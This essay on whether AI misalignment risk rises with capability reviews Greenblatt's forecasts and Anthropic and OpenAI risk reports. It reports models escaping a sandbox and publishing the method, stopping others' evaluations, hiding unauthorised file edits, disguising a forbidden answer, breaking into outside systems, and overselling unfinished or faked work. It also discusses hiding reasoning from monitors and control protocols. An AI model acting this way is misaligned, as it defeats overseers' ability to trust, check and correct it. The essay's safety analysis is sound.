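If Greenblatt is right, signs of scheming should be more common in stronger models. The relevant comparisons mostly concern the ability to hide scheming, and even there the results are mixed. In March 2026 OpenAI measured how well a range of reasoning models could control their own chains of thought when asked to, since a model that can do this might hide incriminating thoughts. Success rates ran from 0.1% to 15.4%. Larger models did better, which is consistent with Greenblatt's post. But control fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more training after the initial text-prediction stage, although both usually make a model more capable.

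That second result may not be stable. By November, OpenAI had found that both reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview's covert abilities were somewhat stronger than those of earlier models but still low. Together, these results suggest that models are becoming better able to hide their reasoning and actions, with exceptions that depend on how a company trains its models.

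Disposition did not worsen with capability on OpenAI's alignment tests, where Astra did better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability, because OpenAI may also have trained the two models differently. Researchers at OpenAI saw no sign of Astra concealing reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and they think its ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

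## Observations of models in use

Scheming is hard to detect, but a company running a model can see how much access the model has and much of what it does with that access. Some companies now publish their own assessments of the risk. In April 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered both better aligned and riskier than any it had released before.

### Claude Mythos Preview

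Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic decided against a general release. The company used it internally and gave a small number of partners access for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as the company's best-aligned release on nearly every available measure. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of serious harm from its misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

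Anthropic compared two mountaineering guides to explain how a more careful model can also pose more risk. A careful, seasoned guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide has the skill to take them to the most dangerous parts. This added danger can outweigh the guide's care. Similarly, people give a more capable model harder and more sensitive work, where it can do more damage if something goes wrong.

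Anthropic estimated the risk by asking whether the model would attempt something harmful and, separately, whether the attempt would succeed. It considered six ways the model could cause harm. In four, the model sabotages its assigned work, for example by deliberately holding back on safety research, leaving back doors in code, or poisoning its successors' training data. In the other two, it copies itself to an outside server or runs an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's machines.

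Mythos Preview had the opportunity to attempt most of this. Anthropic's staff used it for research, model training, security and work on safeguards for deployed models, often as an autonomous agent. It had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic conceded that it couldn't rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the six routes. Greenblatt had predicted wider use a year earlier on the Redwood Research blog, and he was right about Anthropic.

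Anthropic wrote that its staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom and checked on it less often than earlier models because it was so reliable and well aligned. Better alignment can therefore make a rare failure more damaging.

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might manage every task on the six routes if it had enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again, so Anthropic could not count on the model being too weak. The argument for low risk depended on the model's apparent lack of harmful goals, on monitoring, and on the model's limited ability to do such tasks covertly.

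In security tests, Mythos Preview reliably turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, though the test setup lacked some of the browser's defences. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous frontier model, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though the simulated networks had weak security and nobody defending them. It failed on a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a computer sealed off so that a model can't affect anything else.

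### Rare but serious failures

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped, found a way onto the wider internet and sent the message, which the researcher received. It then posted details of its method, unasked, on several obscure but public websites. In another case, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation running on a server. It stopped all the similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

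In a few cases the model also hid what it had done. One version came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method it had been told not to use. It then worked out its own answer, reasoning that the one it submitted shouldn't be suspiciously accurate. Another version found a way to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity in such episodes, they found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion.

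These cover-ups made up less than 0.001% of interactions, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. It was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of egregious misalignment, but better evidence of what a skilled model can do when it disregards a restriction, whatever the motive.

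Anthropic learned about the problem mainly by using Mythos Preview. It had reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, but later admitted that it hadn't known how much risk the early versions posed. Its automated tests had trouble imitating long sessions on computers connected to a network, where the worst behaviour occurred. Greater capability also made ordinary supervision harder, since a more skilled model often chooses methods that a typical user wouldn't think of and may not recognise as risky. This would make any kind of misalignment harder to catch, though Greenblatt's post doesn't list it separately.

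Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions or destroying whatever stood in its way. Greenblatt worries that such corrections can teach a model to misbehave more discreetly, and Anthropic took some care to avoid this. The tasks didn't reward finishing the work, so the model gained nothing by cheating quietly. In some of them, the misbehaviour had already happened when the model took over, and it learned to admit what had gone wrong. The improvement in the final version suggests that correction doesn't have to make a model better at concealment, at least at this level of capability.

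During Mythos Preview's training, a technical error gave the programs that scored the model access to its chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write what scores well and leave out what would count against it. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had much effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning. The same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6.

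Overall, the evidence supports two of Greenblatt's reasons, wider use and greater ability to cause harm, but not a rising chance of egregious misalignment. In every assessment that separated the model's inclinations from its abilities, Mythos Preview appeared less risky than Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic put less weight than before on the good record of its earlier models, because the jump in capability was larger than usual.

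Anthropic said it would probably rate a much more capable model with the same inclinations as Mythos Preview as even riskier. Risk will therefore grow if safeguards only stay as good as they are, and the company concluded that it must improve them at an accelerating rate. It saw no fundamental barrier to doing this for current and near-future models, but it called success "far from guaranteed".

Anthropic is judging its own model here and doesn't quantify "very low", so outsiders can't tell how much the risk rose. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest in sounding reassuring, its admission that the risk rose is more credible than its claim that the risk remained very low.

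### Later assessments

For a few months the pattern held within model families. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which was less capable than the company's best model, rated the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic (2026) also rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, reported no new concerning alignment properties.

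In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an unreleased internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

The incidents took place during security tests that another organisation had built. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic announced three such cases on 30 July and later found a fourth. Its staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In a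 separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In all of these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic blamed the cases on a failure of operational security and on two faults in the models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had reported both faults in earlier system cards. The cases also fit awkwardly into Greenblatt's distinction between access that people choose to give an AI and power that it takes for itself, because the models in the four misconfigured tests got their internet connection by mistake.

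The higher rating only partly supports the idea that risk rises with capability. In September, Anthropic attributed it to increased uncertainty after the incident disclosures, not to a more capable model. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, three months before the assessment of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Some of the apparent increase was therefore risk that the company had overlooked.

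The rating has stayed at "low" since then. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major AI releases, tentatively agreed with the rating for November's Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also fits the guide comparison, because it has better alignment results and more dangerous cybersecurity skills. Neither company has measured how much of the change in risk comes from capability.

Meanwhile, reliance on the models has grown. In August Anthropic didn't yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its internal AI research, according to a news report carried by Webull, a trading platform. By November METR estimated that AI was speeding up that research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). These figures measure how much the models help, and a large speed-up is possible even if people check every step.

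The case for a low risk rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August still depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Another limitation is that models can tell when they are being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

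Outside review has so far depended heavily on Anthropic's account. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewed that section of the August report solely from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

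### Overselling and cheating

Working with Anthropic's models gave Greenblatt a less favourable view of them. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he wrote that over months of use, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often presented unfinished or sloppy work as a success.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so it could handle interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add the interruption handling or test anything, and the existing tests passed only because the code they checked hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

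Greenblatt tried to stop such behaviour with a checklist. The model could finish only after outputting a statement that it had completed every item, but it sometimes output the statement without having done so. He also had other copies of the model review the work. They caught many problems, but they often overestimated what the first copy had achieved because of its write-up, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

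Outright cheating was most common when a task was very hard and no program could cleanly check the result. For example, a model building an attack on a piece of software may reasonably simulate some parts while it works on others, but Greenblatt found that models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a real success. On certain kinds of tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. It seemed to cheat more than Opus 4.5, but Greenblatt had started assigning harder tasks around its release, so the difference is weak evidence that the newer model was more inclined to cheat.

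Greenblatt tentatively calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to make its work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects that training caused it. If graders can't easily check a piece of work, a model may score better by skipping the parts where failure would be obvious without saying so. He thinks the result is a jumble of habits and drives that worked in training, with no single goal behind them.

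Greenblatt doesn't call this behavior scheming. He saw no sign of intentional sabotage, and the models usually admitted a problem as soon as someone asked the right question. A scheming model would also try to look as good as possible outside training, but these models repeatedly annoyed their user in ways he could document. Still, the quick admissions are somewhat worrying, because they suggest that the model may have known at some level that the work was incomplete when it reported success.

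Greenblatt's evidence is his personal experience with the models. Many of his long autonomous runs were on large, difficult projects that were hard to check and unlike ordinary programming. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks to see fewer of these problems. But he also expects autonomous use like his to become common, so his experience gives some indication of where the problems will appear next.

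Anthropic had described both models as well aligned, but Greenblatt found them much worse than its system cards had led him to expect. He attributed part of the gap to his own unusual usage and part to Anthropic tuning its models to its own tests and in-house experience. He thought something else was probably involved too, possibly a commercial incentive to understate problems.

He was sceptical of the claims about Mythos Preview for similar reasons, though he was judging only from what Anthropic had published. Models misbehave most near the limit of what they can do. If a company gives each new model the same tasks, the tasks become easier relative to the models' abilities, and a new model may look better aligned without behaving any better on the hardest work people give it. He also noted that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, roughly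 the same as earlier models. He guessed that it oversold its work somewhat less, but that the worst things it might do were worse.

Greenblatt expected the problems he had seen to diminish. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that within a year they would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to the models' usefulness, and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. These forecasts assume that the tasks get harder as the models improve. He was most confident that models would stop quitting early without good reason, and less sure that they would stop overselling. He thought similar misalignment would very likely persist on work that is very difficult to check, where even human experts often disagree about the quality of the result.

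## What the risk estimates imply for the choice of research

Researchers who want to reduce misalignment risk have to decide which AIs to prepare for, and that depends on how dangerous each level of capability is. In his April 2025 post on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt guessed the risk at three levels. He thought AIs that make AI research and development three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His guess was about 5% for AIs that make it ten times as fast, and 25% for AIs just capable enough to do all of the research, with humans no longer adding much.

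### What the numbers mean

Greenblatt's levels are values of an AI research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research and development goes with help from AIs. At a multiplier of 3, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would in three without that help.

Greenblatt's percentages cover all the harm these AIs might do through misalignment, not just takeover. A figure of 0.25% means that someone should be willing to swap all that harm for a 0.25% chance of takeover, so lesser harms count in proportion to how bad they are. In an invented case, a 0.15% chance of takeover and a 1% chance of sabotage one tenth as bad would together make 0.25%.

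He also assumes that the risk is "basically unmitigated", meaning that the company makes no special effort against egregious misalignment that isn't obvious, though it still does what is useful for other reasons, such as ordinary computer security. A company that takes serious precautions should face a lower risk than he estimates. Greenblatt called his estimates very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the AIs, which people will be able to inspect once the AIs exist.

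A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Greenblatt's own, shows how the risk could climb so steeply:

risk = chance of egregious misalignment × expected harm if misaligned

In the table below, harm is a share of the harm of a full takeover. Only the risk column comes from Greenblatt. The chances of misalignment are invented, and the harm is calculated from the other two columns.

| AI research multiplier | Greenblatt's risk estimate | Invented chance of misalignment | Expected harm if misaligned |
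|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.25% | 5% | 5% of a takeover |
| 10x | 5% | 15% | 33% of a takeover |
| Full automation | 25% | 25% | 100% of a takeover |

The risk rises a hundredfold from 3x to full automation. The chance of misalignment rises only fivefold, so the expected harm from a misaligned AI must rise twentyfold. In this example, the increase comes more from misaligned AIs having greater permissions and skill than from misalignment becoming more common.

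If harm can't exceed a full takeover, and egregious misalignment is the only source of the risk, then a 25% risk requires at least a 25% chance of egregious misalignment. Someone who puts that chance at 10% for AIs that fully automate research can't accept Greenblatt's figure, however dangerous they think a misaligned AI would be.

### Where AI research is on this scale

Greenblatt's estimate of the multiplier was still close to 1 in April 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times faster would, but made AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Some progress comes from training on more data with more computing power, and faster engineers don't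 provide either.

Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a much higher figure. After spending 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of at most 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

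The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4x. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI may not have caused all of the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI, which would make AI's contribution about 1.8x if the pace has doubled. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive. Counting that extra computing power would cut AI's share to less than half of the acceleration, which would put its contribution below 1.5x.

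Other, much larger figures measure something different. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working for Anthropic's models to improve twice as fast. Part of the improvement comes from more computing power for training, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than overall progress, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Experiments also need computing power, so in a simple model the labour speed-up has to be the square of the algorithmic one, or about 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her guess to about 10 times.

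Anthropic may therefore be near 10x in labour but only about 2x in progress. Greenblatt wrote of AIs that "3x AI R&D", which most naturally refers to the research as a whole, so the relevant figure is about 2x, below his lowest level. Extrapolating smoothly from his estimates for 3x and 10x gives a risk of about 0.1% at 2x, though two guesses are a poor basis for extrapolation. Using the labour figure instead would give 5%, about fifty times as much.

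It is even less certain how long the remaining levels will take. In the August interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. After METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that simply extrapolating the acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year.

### Misalignment first, most of the danger later

Greenblatt predicted that egregious misalignment would become plausible well before most of the danger arrived. He defined "plausible" as a chance above 5% that it arises without researchers inducing it. He set the threshold for the later danger at a risk more than 3% as bad as takeover, assuming no focused countermeasures.

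The formula above makes this order look likely. When the chance of misalignment first reaches 5%, the risk can exceed 3% only if a misaligned AI would do more than 60% of the harm of a takeover. An AI with modest skill and few permissions would do far less harm than that. Greenblatt allows that readable reasoning could change this order by keeping misalignment unlikely until AIs already had great skill and wide permissions.

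AI is still early in this sequence, according to Greenblatt's later estimates. In April 2026 he thought there was perhaps a 0.5% chance that the best internal models, such as Mythos Preview, were scheming in a moderately coherent way, and he expected it to be several times higher by the end of the year. Even a fivefold rise would leave it at 2.5%. But he made the estimate before GPT-6 Astra, whose much longer time horizon without chain of thought is a reason to raise it.

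The order affects how useful trustedness evaluations are. These evaluations test whether a model is capable enough that it could plausibly be egregiously misaligned, for example by measuring how well it reasons without writing anything down. A company can use them to decide when to start worrying about misalignment and to choose trusted models, which are too weak in relevant ways to be scheming. In a typical control scheme, a trusted model checks a stronger model's work and sends anything suspicious to a person. This protects the company only if the trusted model isn't scheming too.

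Greenblatt thinks the alarm matters less than it might seem, because it would go off while AIs still couldn't do much harm. Someone would then have to use a capability test to persuade executives to pay for precautions against a danger that was mostly still to come. He expects that before the risk becomes huge, AIs will be so clearly powerful that precautions will be much easier to argue for. By then they might be close to automating the work of research engineers. So if people want to trigger costly precautions by showing that misalignment is plausible, he advises them to focus on highly capable AIs that companies already use heavily, at least internally. He doesn't lower his estimate of how useful the tests are for choosing trusted models, which a company needs to do whether or not anyone is alarmed.

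I think this advice is sound, but it doesn't justify much delay. Anthropic already uses its models heavily, and Cotra says its staff informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. If progress keeps accelerating, AIs may become very dangerous soon after they become obviously powerful, so researchers need to have their demonstrations ready before then.

People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

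### Reasons to study weaker models

In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (May 2025), Greenblatt mostly agreed that research on current models is a poor use of effort if most of the danger comes from highly capable AIs. But he gave two reasons why models about as capable as those of May 2025 could still matter later.

Current models might be the best trusted models available, because companies may be unable to build much stronger ones while staying confident that they aren't scheming. Researchers could prepare for this by practising control schemes with current models, perhaps by having the models try to "control" humans.

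Some experiments also need a model that researchers can trust. For example, researchers might test a method for detecting misalignment by training one copy of a model to misbehave subtly and checking whether the method can tell it from the original. If the original is already misaligned, the comparison doesn't show whether the method works. Trusted models also help researchers notice when a stronger model is hiding its abilities. If scores rise steadily across the trusted models but level off or fall at the stronger one, the stronger model may be underperforming on purpose.

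Greenblatt predicted that the best trusted models would end up much stronger than those of May 2025, and his estimate of 0.5% for models like Mythos Preview suggests that this has happened. He thought this prediction was most likely to be wrong if AI progressed quickly, so the acceleration at Anthropic is some new reason for concern.

His other reason is that computing power may become scarcer than research labour. Most safety work currently has too few human researchers. Once AIs do the research, labour becomes plentiful, and the computing power needed for experiments may limit progress instead. In Greenblatt's model, as Tadepalli describes it, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power speeds up progress only about 3.5 times.

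Automated researchers would therefore have good reason to shrink their experiments. Greenblatt imagines an experiment that runs a model a million times, while the AI researcher setting it up needs only a thousand runs. Suppose the researcher could use ten times as many runs, 10,000, to find an equally useful version of the experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute. The smaller experiment would use as much compute as 10,000 runs of the large model, so the total would fall from about a million runs to the equivalent of 20,000. Real experiments won't shrink this neatly, but Greenblatt thinks that putting a lot of effort into making them smaller will probably be worthwhile at some point. In the extreme case, most of the value of safety research before human effort stops mattering could come from work with models no more capable than those of May 2025.

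This is consistent with his advice about demonstrations. A weak model's misbehaviour in a laboratory is unlikely to persuade a company to accept costly precautions, but weak models can still be useful for developing methods. Greenblatt favours methods that should, for principled reasons, keep working on much stronger models, as well as test beds that automated researchers could later use cheaply and often.

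### What kind of evidence would persuade people

Researchers also have to decide what kind of evidence to look for. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (Redwood Research, April 2025), Greenblatt argues that people will take strong action only if the evidence rests at least partly on bad behaviour that many humans can understand. He asks readers to imagine a tool that reads a model's internal activity and reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident. However well researchers had tested the tool, he doubts that decision-makers would stop using the model if nobody could see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation.

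Such tools can still help. They might lead researchers to a situation where the model does something plainly harmful, though searching too hard for one could make almost any model look misaligned. They can also support one interpretation of an action people have already seen. Even if a detector persuades few people, researchers can use it to test ways of preventing misalignment, and employees who believe it can be more careful with the model.

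Researchers who favour interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, objected that this distinction is misplaced. They argued that if a good detector flags deception, they can investigate and either find the bad behaviour or learn that it was a false alarm. One of them worried that the argument would discourage people from doing useful work. Others thought that a strong track record could eventually make internal evidence persuasive by itself, much as doctors act on abnormal brain recordings in patients without visible symptoms. Greenblatt agreed that a track record would help, but doubted it would help much unless detectors had repeatedly been right about misalignment in models companies actually use.

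Greenblatt and his critics largely agree on how to use interpretability. They disagree more about whether decision-makers would ever act before seeing bad behaviour. Recent events at Anthropic fit Greenblatt's more sceptical view, since the company raised its risk rating after its models had broken into real systems. But one case is weak evidence, and no detector yet has the kind of track record his critics have in mind.

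### Work that people can't easily check

In April 2026, Greenblatt connected his risk estimates to the sloppy work he had seen from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He notes in a footnote to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the chance of scheming, and the damage it could do, depend mostly on a model's underlying capability and less on how well training has taught it to do a good job. If a model wastes its ability on work that only looks good, a company needs a more capable and therefore riskier model to get the same amount of useful research.

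Safety research may suffer most from this. Suppose an AI speeds up AI research tenfold but safety research only threefold, because safety work is harder to check. On Greenblatt's estimates, the company would run a 5% risk, while its safety researchers would get only the speed-up he associates with a 0.25% risk.

Greenblatt has reason to expect such a gap. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said companies can train models on small AI research tasks that a program can score, such as getting a model to a target level of performance in half the time. Researchers can also measure partial progress on these tasks. Nobody has a comparable way to score a new argument about how to align an AI far smarter than humans.

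Greenblatt therefore advises safety researchers to concentrate on very hard-to-check tasks and try to make AIs useful for conceptual research. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix sloppy software engineering, and they might fix it with better training data for checkable tasks, which would help little with conceptual work. He isn't very confident about this advice. Better methods could also make AI companies more successful and speed up AI progress, which he thinks is generally bad, so he also sees promise in pressing the companies to work harder on the problem themselves.

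Where the problems were worst, Greenblatt's prompts and AI reviewers solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another. He thinks researchers will eventually need difficult tests of how well AIs do open-ended work that is very hard to check, and will need to train AIs to do well on those tests.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects to concentrating on scheming in early AIs. He argues that early AIs endanger people mainly by doing poor safety research, and that most of the danger comes from later, much more powerful systems built using that research. A company could catch every schemer in its first generation of automated researchers and still lose control of a later generation because it trusted a flawed alignment method that had looked right.

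Greenblatt largely shares this concern. He now thinks the most likely problem around the time AI research becomes fully automated is what he calls "Slopolis", where even highly capable AIs do poor work that looks good, in areas where people struggle to judge quality. He believes that making vastly superhuman AI even moderately safe, with a takeover chance below 30% for example, will require AIs to do a lot of original alignment research that humans can't evaluate well. He is more optimistic than Wentworth that some employees at AI companies will notice the problem and that countermeasures will help.

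Greenblatt's risk estimates may understate how much depends on early AIs, because an honest but careless AI adds little to the risk of egregious misalignment. But he doesn't conclude that research on scheming can wait, since he thinks companies will probably adopt neuralese or opaque memory before AI research is fully automated.
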